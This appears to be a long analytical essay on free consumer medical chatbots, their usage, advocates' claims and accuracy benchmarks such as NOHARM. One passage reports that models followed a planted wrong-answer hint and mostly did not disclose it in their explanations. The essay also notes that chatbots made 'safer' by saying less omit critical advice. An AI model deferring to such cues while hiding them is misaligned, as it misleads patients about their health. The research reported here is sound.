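# Free medical AI and the claim that it will democratise diagnosis

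## What free medical AI is and how people use it

Free medical AI is software that answers people's health questions at no charge. Most of it now runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers in ordinary language. A consumer medical chatbot is an LLM product that members of the public use directly for health questions. Some are built specifically for health, while others are general assistants that people also consult about a rash or a blood test. The general assistant with the most users is OpenAI's ChatGPT. More than 300 million people a week ask it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Advocates expect such tools to bring diagnosis to people who cannot easily see a doctor.

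### Diagnosis and triage

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the body that advises the US government on medicine, describes diagnosis as a cycle. It starts when the patient notices a problem. The patient is probably the first to think about what it might be, and may or may not go to see anyone. A clinician then gathers information, interprets it, settles on a working diagnosis, and repeats the process if something does not fit. The information comes from the history (the patient's account, drawn out by questions), the physical examination, tests, and the opinions of other clinicians. The clinician also keeps in mind a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

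Chest pain is a good everyday example. Many patients who have it do not call it pain. According to the American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021), they often report pressure, tightness, squeezing or burning, and they may feel it in the arm, neck, jaw or upper abdomen. The causes range from trivial to fatal. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2021) reports that only 5.1% of people who come to an emergency department with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the immediate threat of one), and more than half have a cause outside the heart. Because a patient's history seldom identifies the cause, *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), a digest for family doctors, recommends a twelve-lead electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes of arrival. Someone typing to an AI at home can supply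 a history and perhaps some old test results, but not a physical examination or that day's electrocardiogram.

Triage is a separate judgment about how urgently someone needs care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Undertriage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, such as telling a person with a heart attack to rest and see a doctor next week, and it can kill. Overtriage means advising more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending a person with a strained chest muscle to hospital by ambulance. It wastes money and time, and it lengthens the wait for people in the emergency department who are in danger.

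The right triage advice can conflict with the most likely diagnosis. Going by the emergency department figures, a tool that told every patient with chest pain that the cause was not their heart would be right more than half the time but would miss every heart attack. The College wants clinicians to teach patients to call 9-1-1 for acute chest pain, which means acting before anyone knows the cause. A tool can therefore do well on one task and badly on the other, and researchers score diagnosis and triage separately.

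Testers mostly score these tools with vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient with a known correct answer. A chest pain vignette might give a man's age, a tight feeling that spreads to his left arm, sweating, and a history of smoking. The tester enters these details and looks for "heart attack" in the list of possible conditions. Top-5 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the first five listed. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* reports that, across 548 runs, the tools listed the correct condition first in 206 (37.7%) and among the first five in 279 (51.0%). For emergencies both figures were lower, at 30.9% and 43.1%. Top-5 accuracy is a generous measure for a tool that lay people use, because "heart attack" counts as correct even if it comes fourth, after indigestion, muscle strain and anxiety,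 and a worried person may well stop reading at the first line.

### From search engines to chatbots

People looked up their symptoms online long before LLMs. For more than two decades, as the journalist Andrew Gregory wrote in the Guardian Weekly, people who typed a medical question into Google got a list of links and had to work out which ones applied.

The user of a symptom checker enters age, sex and symptoms, usually by answering a fixed series of questions, and the software returns a list of possible conditions, a triage recommendation, or both. NHS Direct, England's public telephone health service, which nurses staffed from 1998, offered symptom checkers on its website and later as phone apps. Private firms followed, including Ada Health, founded in 2011. By 2015 symptom checkers were used widely enough that Wyatt (2015) warned in a BMJ editorial, *Fifty million people use computerised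 self triage*, that few doctors would want politicians to treat them as a cheaper substitute.

In published tests, symptom checkers have usually failed to put the correct diagnosis first. I.M. Matters (2015), the newsletter of the American College of Physicians, reported that researchers ran 45 vignettes through 23 free symptom checkers. The tools put the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and in the top 20 only 58% of the time. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) pooled ten studies covering 48 tools in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* and found similar results, with the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 37.9% of cases, depending on the study. Triage accuracy was higher, at 48.8% to 90.1%.

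Part of that spread comes from differences between the patients. The 19% is from 34 people with inflammatory arthritis, which a doctor would normally confirm with blood tests or scans, and the 37.9% is from 214 low-priority emergency patients. The tools also differed a great deal. On the same set of vignettes, the best symptom checker put the right diagnosis first in 50% of cases and the worst in 5%. Half of the ten studies used simulated cases, and Wallace and colleagues rated most of them at unclear or high risk of bias, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that the tools are weak and uneven.

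General chatbots replaced the questionnaire with a user-led conversation, where the user can type anything, in any order, and get a fluent reply. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described a drawback in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here*. He said a doctor who hears "I have a headache" asks to hear more about it, but the tools did not naturally do that. OpenAI says its 2026 models are better at asking for missing context.

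In May 2024, Google also began showing American users AI Overviews, which are LLM-written summaries above the search links. The company handles more than a billion health queries a day, according to HLTH (2026), and now lets people upload a lab report to Search for interpretation. Many people are therefore reading an LLM's answer when they think they are only googling a symptom.

### The health products of 2026

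On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps, upload photos and files, and ask questions about all of it. It first opened to a small group from a waitlist. People with access still held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. When OpenAI opened the feature to American adults on 23 July, it ended this separation, and ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation if the user permits it. Other large technology companies released rival products within a few months of the January announcement. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compared five such products in April. The table follows that comparison, with OpenAI's July changes added.

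| Product | What it takes in | What it gives back | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Health (OpenAI) | Typed or spoken questions, photos, files; US medical records and Apple Health data | Explanations of results, trends over time, preparation for appointments | Free, with stronger models for subscribers |
| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | Health records, lab results, data from wearables | Summaries, patterns, questions to ask a doctor | Part of a paid subscription |
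| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | Medical records, data from wearables | Lab interpretation, trends, a search for clinicians by place, insurance and language | Waitlist in April; subscription planned |
| One Medical Health AI (Amazon) | The member's own medical records | Answers, bookings, messages to clinicians, prescription renewals | Part of a paid membership |
| Verily Me (Alphabet) | Medical records, photos of meals, questions | Context for symptoms, advice on when to seek care, recommendations from licensed clinicians | Free |

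Connected records give the software the user's medical history, which the old symptom checkers never had. They do little for someone whose chest began to hurt an hour ago, because last year's cholesterol result can't replace an examination today.

OpenAI does not call any of this diagnosis. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", wording that matters a good deal in medical device law. The company's own publicity goes further. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) features Ayrin Santoso of San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision in one eye, which the family blamed on fatigue. Santoso typed the symptoms into ChatGPT and got a short differential diagnosis with triage advice. The reply raised the possibility of a hypertensive crisis and a stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and later recovered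 95% of the vision in that eye.

### Who reads the answer

News coverage often conflates three kinds of product that differ in who reads the output. With a consumer chatbot, usually only the patient reads it. With a clinician's tool, a professional does. OpenAI has separate products of this kind, ChatGPT for Clinicians and OpenAI for Healthcare, and other firms build their own. Margie Albers, a family doctor in Miles City, Montana, uses one program to draft visit notes and another, OpenEvidence, to check diagnoses against guidelines. With a routing service, the patient reads the answer first and can then move to a human clinician within the same service, as members can with Amazon's One Medical. Verily Me also belongs in this group because licensed clinicians review its users' records. Copilot Health is a borderline case because it helps users find a clinician but does not supply one.

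A trained reader has some chance of noticing that an answer is wrong or does not apply to the patient, and most lay readers have much less. Results for one kind of product are therefore weak evidence about another. Athni, for example, cites as an advantage of Copilot Health that a different Microsoft system solved 80% of a set of difficult cases from a medical journal, compared with 20% for experienced physicians. Copilot Health works instead from whatever its users upload and remember to mention.

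### What "free" means

Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, and the company pays to compute the answers. Only two of the five products in the table are free in this sense, and ChatGPT is by far the larger. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), everyone on its free tier can use GPT-5.5 Instant up to a usage cap. In June OpenAI reported that this model did about as well as its best models on its hardest health tests. Five weeks later it gave paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called its strongest model yet for health. Free users may therefore be using a weaker model than the one that produced the newest published results.

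OpenAI benefits from free use because some users become subscribers, and because a person whose whole medical history is in one assistant has a strong reason not to switch to another. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes the launch as a bid for a central place in personal health data, and the company's hiring and acquisitions fit that reading. The head of its health products used to co-lead product at Instagram, and in January OpenAI bought Torch, a startup that merges lab results, medications and recordings of doctor visits, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported.

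OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its models or target advertising. Other health conversations follow the user's ordinary training setting. In January the promise on training covered every conversation in the Health space, but since July it has covered only connected data and conversations that draw on it. Someone who types in symptoms without connecting any data now has to check their training setting to see whether OpenAI may train on the conversation.

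Public services also offer free medical advice. In *ChatGPT wants to be your doctor now* (The Conversation, 2026), three University of Sydney researchers point out that Australians can call a registered nurse at any hour or use a publicly funded symptom checker, both for free. No free service, public or private, pays for the tests or treatment it recommends, so if it advises an electrocardiogram, someone still has to provide one and pay for it.

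### How many people use it

OpenAI counted over 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions in January 2026, and over 300 million in July. It also reported in January that more than 40 million people asked every day and that healthcare made up over 5% of all ChatGPT messages. In October, Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026).

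These figures are all OpenAI's own estimates, and they also cover diet, exercise and insurance paperwork. Insurance paperwork alone accounts for nearly 2 million messages a week in the United States. The Sydney researchers consider it high-risk to ask what symptoms mean and low-risk to ask what a medical term means. OpenAI's totals do not separate the two, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 300 million want something like a diagnosis.

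OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This figure is often cited in arguments about access. If weekends count as closed, clinics are open for 45 of the week's 168 hours. Questions spread evenly over the week would then fall outside clinic hours 73% of the time, or about 60% of the time after allowing eight hours a night for sleep. The reported share is therefore close to what one would expect if people asked questions without regard to whether clinics were open.

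The other figure is for "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. OpenAI reports that people there sent an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week in late 2025. But the same report's state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000. Either the state counts are unlabelled weekly averages, or the 580,000 is really a monthly total and the reported weekly rate is about four times too high.

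## The argument that free AI will democratise diagnosis

Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health, but heavy use does not establish that they come away with a correct diagnosis. To get from free software to democratised diagnosis, an advocate needs six premises:

1. Clinical expertise is scarce and unevenly spread.
2. Serving one more user costs almost nothing.
3. The AI is good enough at diagnosis and triage.
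4. People will use it and describe their symptoms adequately.
5. They will act on the answer.
6. Care is available when they need it.

The premise about the cost of one more user is economic, and the premise about the availability of care concerns health systems. The scarcity premise is both, because a doctor's time is expensive and because governments and insurers influence how many doctors there are and where they work. Researchers can measure the quality of the AI, what people type into it and what they do afterwards.

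Advocates have good evidence that medical care is scarce. TechTarget cites figures from the National Association of Community Health Centers showing that 100 million people in the United States have no usual source of care. According to OpenAI, an average of ten rural American hospitals a year have closed or given up their inpatient beds since 2010. Devex's *AI-human partnership key to future of health care, says Vinod Khosla* quotes the venture capitalist, who has promoted AI doctors for a decade, calling expertise health care's "single scarcest resource". He thinks telehealth is only a short-term fix, because video calls neither add doctors nor make existing ones better.

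Software can reach another patient without anyone training another doctor. "Anything that's computing-based is near zero cost eventually," Khosla said in Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017). Axios' *The big picture* (2018) quotes him expecting an AI physician that would be free in the way Google Maps is free. But a low cost to the company does not guarantee that the service will be free for users. Google can give Maps away because it earns money from it in other ways, and OpenAI still caps free use of ChatGPT, so each answer still costs something to provide.

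### Who makes the claim, and in what words

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known version of the claim on NBC's The Tonight Show in February 2025. He said that over the next decade great medical advice "will become free, commonplace" (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI will end scarcity of medical expertise, Bill Gates says*, March 2025). In the longer transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*, he adds that this solves problems such as "we don't have enough doctors". Gates was forecasting the mid-2030s, so his remark is not evidence about the chatbots of 2026. He was also talking about advice, which can make up for only part of a shortage of doctors, because doctors also examine patients, prescribe and operate.

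Vinod Khosla has written about the subject at much greater length with Neal Khosla, the chief executive of Curai Health, which offers AI-assisted primary care. Their essay, *The Opportunity for AI in Healthcare is here now!*, is undated but cites figures from December 2024. In it they promise "near free expertise" and a chance to "make equity affordable".

Under the essay's proposal, an AI would first have to beat the median physician in each field and win approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. It would then work like a newly qualified doctor, with full supervision for five to seven years, and for the next decade under a supervising physician's licence. Someone would have to pay for those fifteen or more years of human oversight. In one service that the Khoslas describe, a visit with this oversight costs about a tenth as much as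 a typical clinic visit, but it is not free. They concede that many of their claims lack peer-reviewed studies, and they write that a standard LLM is "nowhere near sufficient". The essay is therefore weak support for a free chatbot that no doctor supervises.

By August 2026 Vinod Khosla was making a bolder argument. Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing out the relevant information, making a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They add that once an AI is consistently better than a doctor, having a doctor correct it probably makes care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030, according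 to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist and former White House adviser, but two of his three co-authors are the Khoslas, as Advisory Board (2026) points out, and both work in businesses that could profit if the argument is accepted.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, urges caution in one reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He draws on medicine's decades of work on improving quality, starting from Donabedian's triad, the usual scheme for judging care by its structure, processes and outcomes. All five tasks in the JAMA piece are processes. An AI could do each of them well in an evaluation and still leave patients no healthier, for instance if they never had the medical test it recommended.

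OpenAI words its claims more carefully than the investors do. In January 2026 Fidji Simo, its head of applications, presented ChatGPT Health as a way to tackle problems with access and continuity of care, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*. The fine print ruled out use for diagnosis or treatment. In a chapter of its report that month called "Closing access gaps", the company conceded that AI "will not, on its own, reopen a shuttered hospital", but claimed that ChatGPT helps people in underserved areas to interpret information, prepare for care and find their way around the gaps.

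In England the state is making a related promise. In July 2026 NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* announced an AI triage tool inside the NHS App, the health service's phone app. The tool asks questions that adapt to the patient's replies. It then directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care, or passes the details to clinicians who decide how urgent the case is. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to be available to every app user by April 2028.

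The evidence behind the announcement is one trial at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone. According to *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool or whether they had simply moved from the phone to online requests. A shorter phone queue is useful, but it does not measure triage accuracy.

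### Three meanings of "democratise"

"Democratising" diagnosis can mean giving people access to information, a correct diagnosis, or care. With information, they can find out what a condition is or what a test result means, in language they understand. With a correct diagnosis, they learn what is wrong with them in particular. Access to care means that somebody examines and treats them.

A man whose chest feels tight at midnight can learn from a free chatbot that he may have a strained muscle or be having a heart attack, but the chatbot can't determine which without tests. If it is a heart attack, he needs an ambulance and a hospital that can reopen the blocked artery. His care should begin before the diagnosis, so good triage advice could help him a great deal without democratising diagnosis.

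The three meanings also depend on different premises. Free information requires little more than cheap computing and people who want to use it. A correct diagnosis also requires an AI that is good enough and a user who describes the symptoms adequately. Care requires all of that, and the user must also act on the answer and find a service that is open and affordable. Evidence that information has become free therefore doesn't establish most of the premises in the argument for care.

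The UK government conflated access to care with access to information in *NHS App overhaul will break down barriers to healthcare and reduce inequalities*, a press release of 25 June 2025. It promised that the improved app would "democratise care", and explained that everyone would have the information they need about their conditions and procedures. Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, mentioned the frustration of waiting a year for a knee operation, then promised patients "easy access to information".

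Some of that information could help. One planned feature shows which hospitals have the shortest waits, so a patient who is free to travel might get a new knee sooner. But the feature does not increase the number of operations, and if enough patients choose the hospital with the shortest queue, the queue there will grow. Streeting also said in another UK government press release that the app would become a "doctor in your pocket". The NHS described the same app more soberly in a May 2026 blog post, writing "It's not a doctor or nurse".

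The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023) also argued that nearly free computing could bring "the very best doctor humanly possible" to prisons, rural areas and developing countries. It warned that "democratization of healthcare will not happen on its own", and that the standard of care, the level of skill a court expects of a competent clinician, would have to change to accommodate the technology. Even with that change, prisons would still need people to draw blood and hand out medicine.

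### A doctor, a web search or nothing

Whether an AI is good enough depends on what the person would have had without it. Laura Adams, a senior adviser on AI to the National Academy of Medicine, made this argument to Scientific American, saying that the alternative may be no care at all and that AI is "better than nothing."

A good case for free medical AI can start with people who have no regular doctor. If a woman without one notices her leg swelling on a Saturday night, she needs to learn that a swollen leg can mean a blood clot and that a clot can't wait until Monday. It doesn't take a brilliant diagnostician to tell her this. A chatbot that does so most of the time gives her a chance to get help in time that she would otherwise lack. Because each additional conversation costs so little, even a small average benefit can be worth having across millions of users.

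People who have a doctor may still get inattentive care. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026) describes Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer in Los Angeles who messaged her primary care provider to ask how much protein she should eat. The reply told her to stop smoking and avoid alcohol, though she neither smokes nor drinks. An advocate can fairly say that critics who compare chatbots with an ideal doctor are using a standard that Goldberg's own care did not meet.

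Free medical AI could be worse than no advice, because a frightened person without advice may go to the emergency department out of caution, while a wrong but reassuring answer could keep them at home. Most users could also have searched the web, so web search is a better comparison than no advice. American Family Physician's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a study in which people who used chatbots did no better than a control group with a search engine. If that result holds for current products, free chatbots have so far added little to free search, at least for working out what is wrong.

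Experts disagree about how AI alone compares with a doctor. Robert Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors who use AI, and he calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues think AI-only care will be the better of the two. The disagreement matters for equality. If Wachter is right, free AI will bring lower-grade medicine to people who could not get the best care, which may still help them. If Emanuel and colleagues are right, the cheapest option will also be the best. Gates's "great medical advice" requires something close to this second outcome.

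Critics also pick convenient comparisons. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Presumably almost nobody would, but a patient in an emergency room has already reached the doctors. His question doesn't apply to someone at home who can't decide whether to go. An advocate who promises a great doctor and then defends the product as better than nothing has switched to a much weaker claim.

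### Heavy use as a sign of failed access

Robert Shpiner, of the medical school at UCLA, made the main objection in "Why patients ask the chatbot first", a commentary published in the Annals of Internal Medicine on 28 July 2026. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). He thinks warnings about inaccuracy are correct but leave out why people turn to chatbots at all. If he is right, OpenAI's weekly user counts partly measure how hard it is to see a doctor, and it is odd to celebrate them as progress on access. Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist, makes a similar point in Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*, suggesting that patients might go online less often if they could reach their medical teams more easily.

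Poor access to care explains only part of the demand, though. In a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, about one in five cited the lack of an appointment or a regular provider, and a similar share cited cost. Larger shares wanted quick answers, information before a visit, or privacy. Many people would presumably still ask a chatbot in a country with enough doctors.

The objection is stronger as a warning about policy. A government or insurer that can offer a free chatbot may feel less pressure to pay for clinics. Earlier in 2026 NHS England justified its triage tool by saying that the "money isn't there" to meet demand in general practice by other means, according to Pulse. Its chief executive, Jim Mackey, hopes the tool will let the patients who most need a GP see one sooner, which may well be a sensible way to share out appointments but does not increase their number.

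Advocates have two replies. The first is that taking the chatbot away would not create a single extra appointment, so patients would lose the help and still have to wait. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to ban the tools. The second, more ambitious reply is that AI can create capacity. Khosla and Khosla expect that doctors who supervise AI could care for at least twice as many patients with no extra work, and that the added capacity could quickly end shortages in primary care. Their argument depends on AI that works inside a medical practice, with a doctor who oversees it and an insurer who pays for the oversight. They call billing and incentives the biggest structural obstacle. A stand-alone chatbot might free some appointments by preventing needless visits, but it could also fill them by prompting worried people to see a doctor.

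Shpiner's view is closer to the Khoslas' than the dispute suggests. He would like practices to offer patients their own AI platform and have staff review the overnight conversations the next day, much as an emergency department nurse reviews the previous day's discharges. Staff would then call a patient who had reported, for example, blood running from an ear. This would connect the AI's answers to a place where the patient can get care, which free general chatbots mostly do not do.

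### When each step works 80% of the time

Suppose the AI knows enough in 80% of cases, 80% of users describe their symptoms adequately, 80% act on the answer, and 80% can get the care they need. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, about 41% of people get through all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows how a process can fail most people even when each step works for most of those who reach it. A perfect AI would raise the total only to 51%, because each of the other three steps would still fail a fifth of the people who reached it.

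A total of 41% could still be an improvement if, say, only 25% of the same people would have reached the right care through a web search or on their own. People can also reach the right care after a wrong answer. If the chatbot wrongly suggests gallstones to someone having a heart attack, they may still go to hospital, where doctors find the heart attack.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. The share of people who get through could be anywhere from 20%, if each step failed a different fifth of people, to 80%, if the same people succeeded at every step. Advantages probably cluster, so that someone who can describe symptoms clearly in writing is probably also more likely to have a regular doctor, insurance and an employer who allows time off.

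Suppose half the population succeeds at each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, which keeps the average at 80%. The share who get through every step rises to about 50%, which is higher than under independence. But 81% of the advantaged half get through and only 18% of the other half do, and that second group contains most of the people advocates of free AI say they want to reach.

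## How accurate the AI is when it is given the whole case

The argument for free AI diagnosis depends on the AI being accurate enough. The easiest way to test this is to give it a complete written case, with no patient involved, and check its answer. The share of cases it gets right is its model-alone accuracy. People who have to describe their own symptoms usually get worse results from the same AI, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction of how well it will work for them.

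Researchers test medical AI in three ways. Licensing exams have one right answer per question. In graded conversations, replies are graded against a list, written by physicians in advance, of what a good reply should contain. In harm ratings, physicians judge what could happen to a patient if somebody acted on the answer. Recent models score around 90% on the exams but do much less well on the harm ratings. Part of the difference comes from who wrote the input and how much of a doctor's work that person had already done.

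### Exam questions and graded conversations

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of 2025 on 100 random questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 got 92% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89% and Claude Opus 4.1 86%. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but all three scores would be very good for an exam candidate.

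An exam question leaves the candidate only the last step of a diagnosis. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about a 46-year-old woman with double vision and eye pain. It also lists her recent weight loss, missed periods, fast pulse, moist palms, enlarged thyroid, bulging eyes and fine tremor. Somebody had to ask about her periods, feel her neck and decide which findings to include. The candidate then has to recognise an overactive thyroid and pick from a list what it has done to her eyes. The questions patients type into search engines are more like "How do I get rid of my headache?" or "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?"

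A misleading line in the question can also sharply lower a model's exam score. Afolabi and her colleagues added a sentence to each question naming one option as the correct answer. When the named option was wrong, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude did so about half the time. Patients don't name an answer option, but plenty of them write that they're sure it's only heartburn, and the experiment is a reason to worry that a chatbot will go along with them.

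Graded conversations are closer to how people use chatbots. In OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, the model writes a free-text reply in a health conversation and is graded on how many of the physicians' criteria for that conversation the reply meets. Draelos and colleagues object that a model loses marks for an unsafe statement only if a clinician anticipated it when writing the criteria. There are endless ways to give bad advice, so most would go unpenalised. The objection is weaker for omissions, because a criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" catches any reply that fails to do so.

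HealthBench Professional, a 2026 companion benchmark, uses real chats by clinicians, who know which details matter. A good score is therefore stronger evidence about clinicians' tools than about consumer chatbots. OpenAI makes both the benchmark and some of the models tested on it, which is a reason to want independent tests as well.

### How NOHARM measures possible harm

The most detailed harm ratings come from *First, do NOHARM*, by clinicians and data scientists centred on Stanford and Harvard. They posted it in December 2025 and released a thoroughly revised version in July 2026. NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine.

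The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. The team picked cases with enough detail and clinical significance, then changed particulars so that nobody could identify the patients. Reviewing specialists amended the recommended plan or filled in missing details in 61% of cases. An LLM generated 20 changes to each case, such as an addition to the medical history, and the specialists picked ten that should not affect the advice. These variations brought the total to 1,100 tasks.

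One case shows how much information the AI is given. A 68-year-old woman with stage IV melanoma had a grade 3 infusion reaction five days after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. The reaction has passed, she wants to continue treatment, and her doctor asks whether she can. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion, more slowly and with protective medication, which the researchers present as the weaker answer. The question gives the cancer's stage, the drug, the diagnosis of an infusion reaction and its grade, whereas the patient herself might have written that she turned blue and shook.

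To score the answers, the team asked eight LLMs for good and bad ways to manage each case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29, all board-certified, then rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's scores. At least two of the three were specialists.

Leaving out an option that scores 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one that scores 3 or less is an error of commission. Options that score from 4 to 6 are equivocal and carry no harm. The harm is severe for a score of 9 or 1, moderate for 8 or 2, and mild for 7 or 3. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. If they disagreed, the team moved it down a level.

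An LLM then matches each answer against the list of options, and another checks the result. The researchers compared this automatic grader with three physicians on 1,410 items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.80 with the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.78 with one another. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a jury of LLMs judge the harm as well. That would be much cheaper, but it would remove the specialists whose judgement defines harm in NOHARM.

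The July version also gives each answer an overall score, in which a severe item counts 24 times as much as a mild one and a moderate item 8 times as much. If a good answer has to contain one severe item and three mild ones, an answer with only the severe item covers 24 of 27 points, or 89%, while one with only the three mild items covers 11%. The overall score combines this coverage with the weighted share of the AI's recommendations that the experts thought appropriate, and it stays low if either part is low.

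### What NOHARM found

The researchers tested 20 LLMs and four AI tools for clinicians that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases drew an answer that could cause severe harm. The lowest rate was for LiSA, a tool for clinicians, not a free chatbot. Its maker, AMBOSS, announced the result in *Independent benchmark* (2026).

The 31 systems in the December version of the study ranged from about 9% to 22%. The five best were statistically tied, and four of them were general models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The clinicians' tools did better in July, but the team had changed the scoring by then, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

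More than 80% of the severe errors in the July version were omissions. The typical dangerous answer leaves out a critical test or an urgent follow-up, though everything in it may be correct. In the December analysis, models with a middling level of restraint were the safest, because those that made only a few, safe recommendations left too much out. Developers who try to make a medical chatbot safer by having it say less may therefore make it more dangerous.

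The general models did their best only when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while the clinicians' tools needed no such prompt. The clinicians' tools were also less affected when the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case. Someone who types a bare question into a free chatbot and adds irrelevant details is therefore likely to get a worse answer.

Some models did better than doctors. In December the team gave 30 of the cases to ten board-certified internists, who could search the web and medical references but not use AI. On a safety score, the best model was 9.7 percentage points above the doctors and the weakest was 19.2 points below them. The group was small, and the doctors were generalists answering questions that other generalists had sent to specialists.

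The July version has a larger experiment with 101 physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases in a randomised order, two with ordinary references, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI assistance improved the plans, but doctors with AI still scored lower than many AI systems working alone, because they often left out good recommendations the AI had made. If they had added all the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than the AI's.

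Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors with AI, while Emanuel expects it to come from AI alone. The result favours Emanuel, given how doctors use AI now. The doctors sent the AI an average of 1.8 messages per case. The combination has unused potential, so Wachter could still be right if doctors can be persuaded to read the AI's advice more carefully.

### Why potential harm is not a rate of harm

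In 24.6% of the cases, the worst model's answer contained at least one error that three physicians agreed could severely harm a patient if somebody followed the answer and did nothing else. This is not the share of patients the model would hurt, and the researchers warn that their figures are not "real-world clinical event rates". If an answer leaves out a test for a blood clot, for example, the patient is harmed only if the doctor also fails to think of the test, the patient has a clot, and the delay matters. Most people who ought to have the test turn out not to have a clot.

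The automatic grader is also strict. It often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well do without being told.

The researchers included a baseline that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI they tested. This supports the "better than nothing" defence of free chatbots, but only for patients like these. A primary care doctor had found each problem puzzling enough to consult a specialist, and the team then selected cases for clinical significance. Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache or a cough would be fine if they did nothing. For them, the baseline would look far safer, and a needless drug or test would count more heavily against the AI.

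The study overstates how well consumer chatbots would serve laypeople for other reasons too. Its cases are complete and written in a doctor's words, and it assumes a reader who can order a blood test. A layperson who gets an incomplete answer lacks the clinical training to fill in what is missing, and may not have a doctor either.

### Questions in patients' own words

Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on 222 medical-advice questions that people commonly put to search engines. The questions were about diagnosis or treatment in internal medicine, women's health and children's health. Between September and December 2024, two members of the team pasted each question, with no further instructions, into the public version of each chatbot, which produced 888 answers in total. Fifteen physicians then rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

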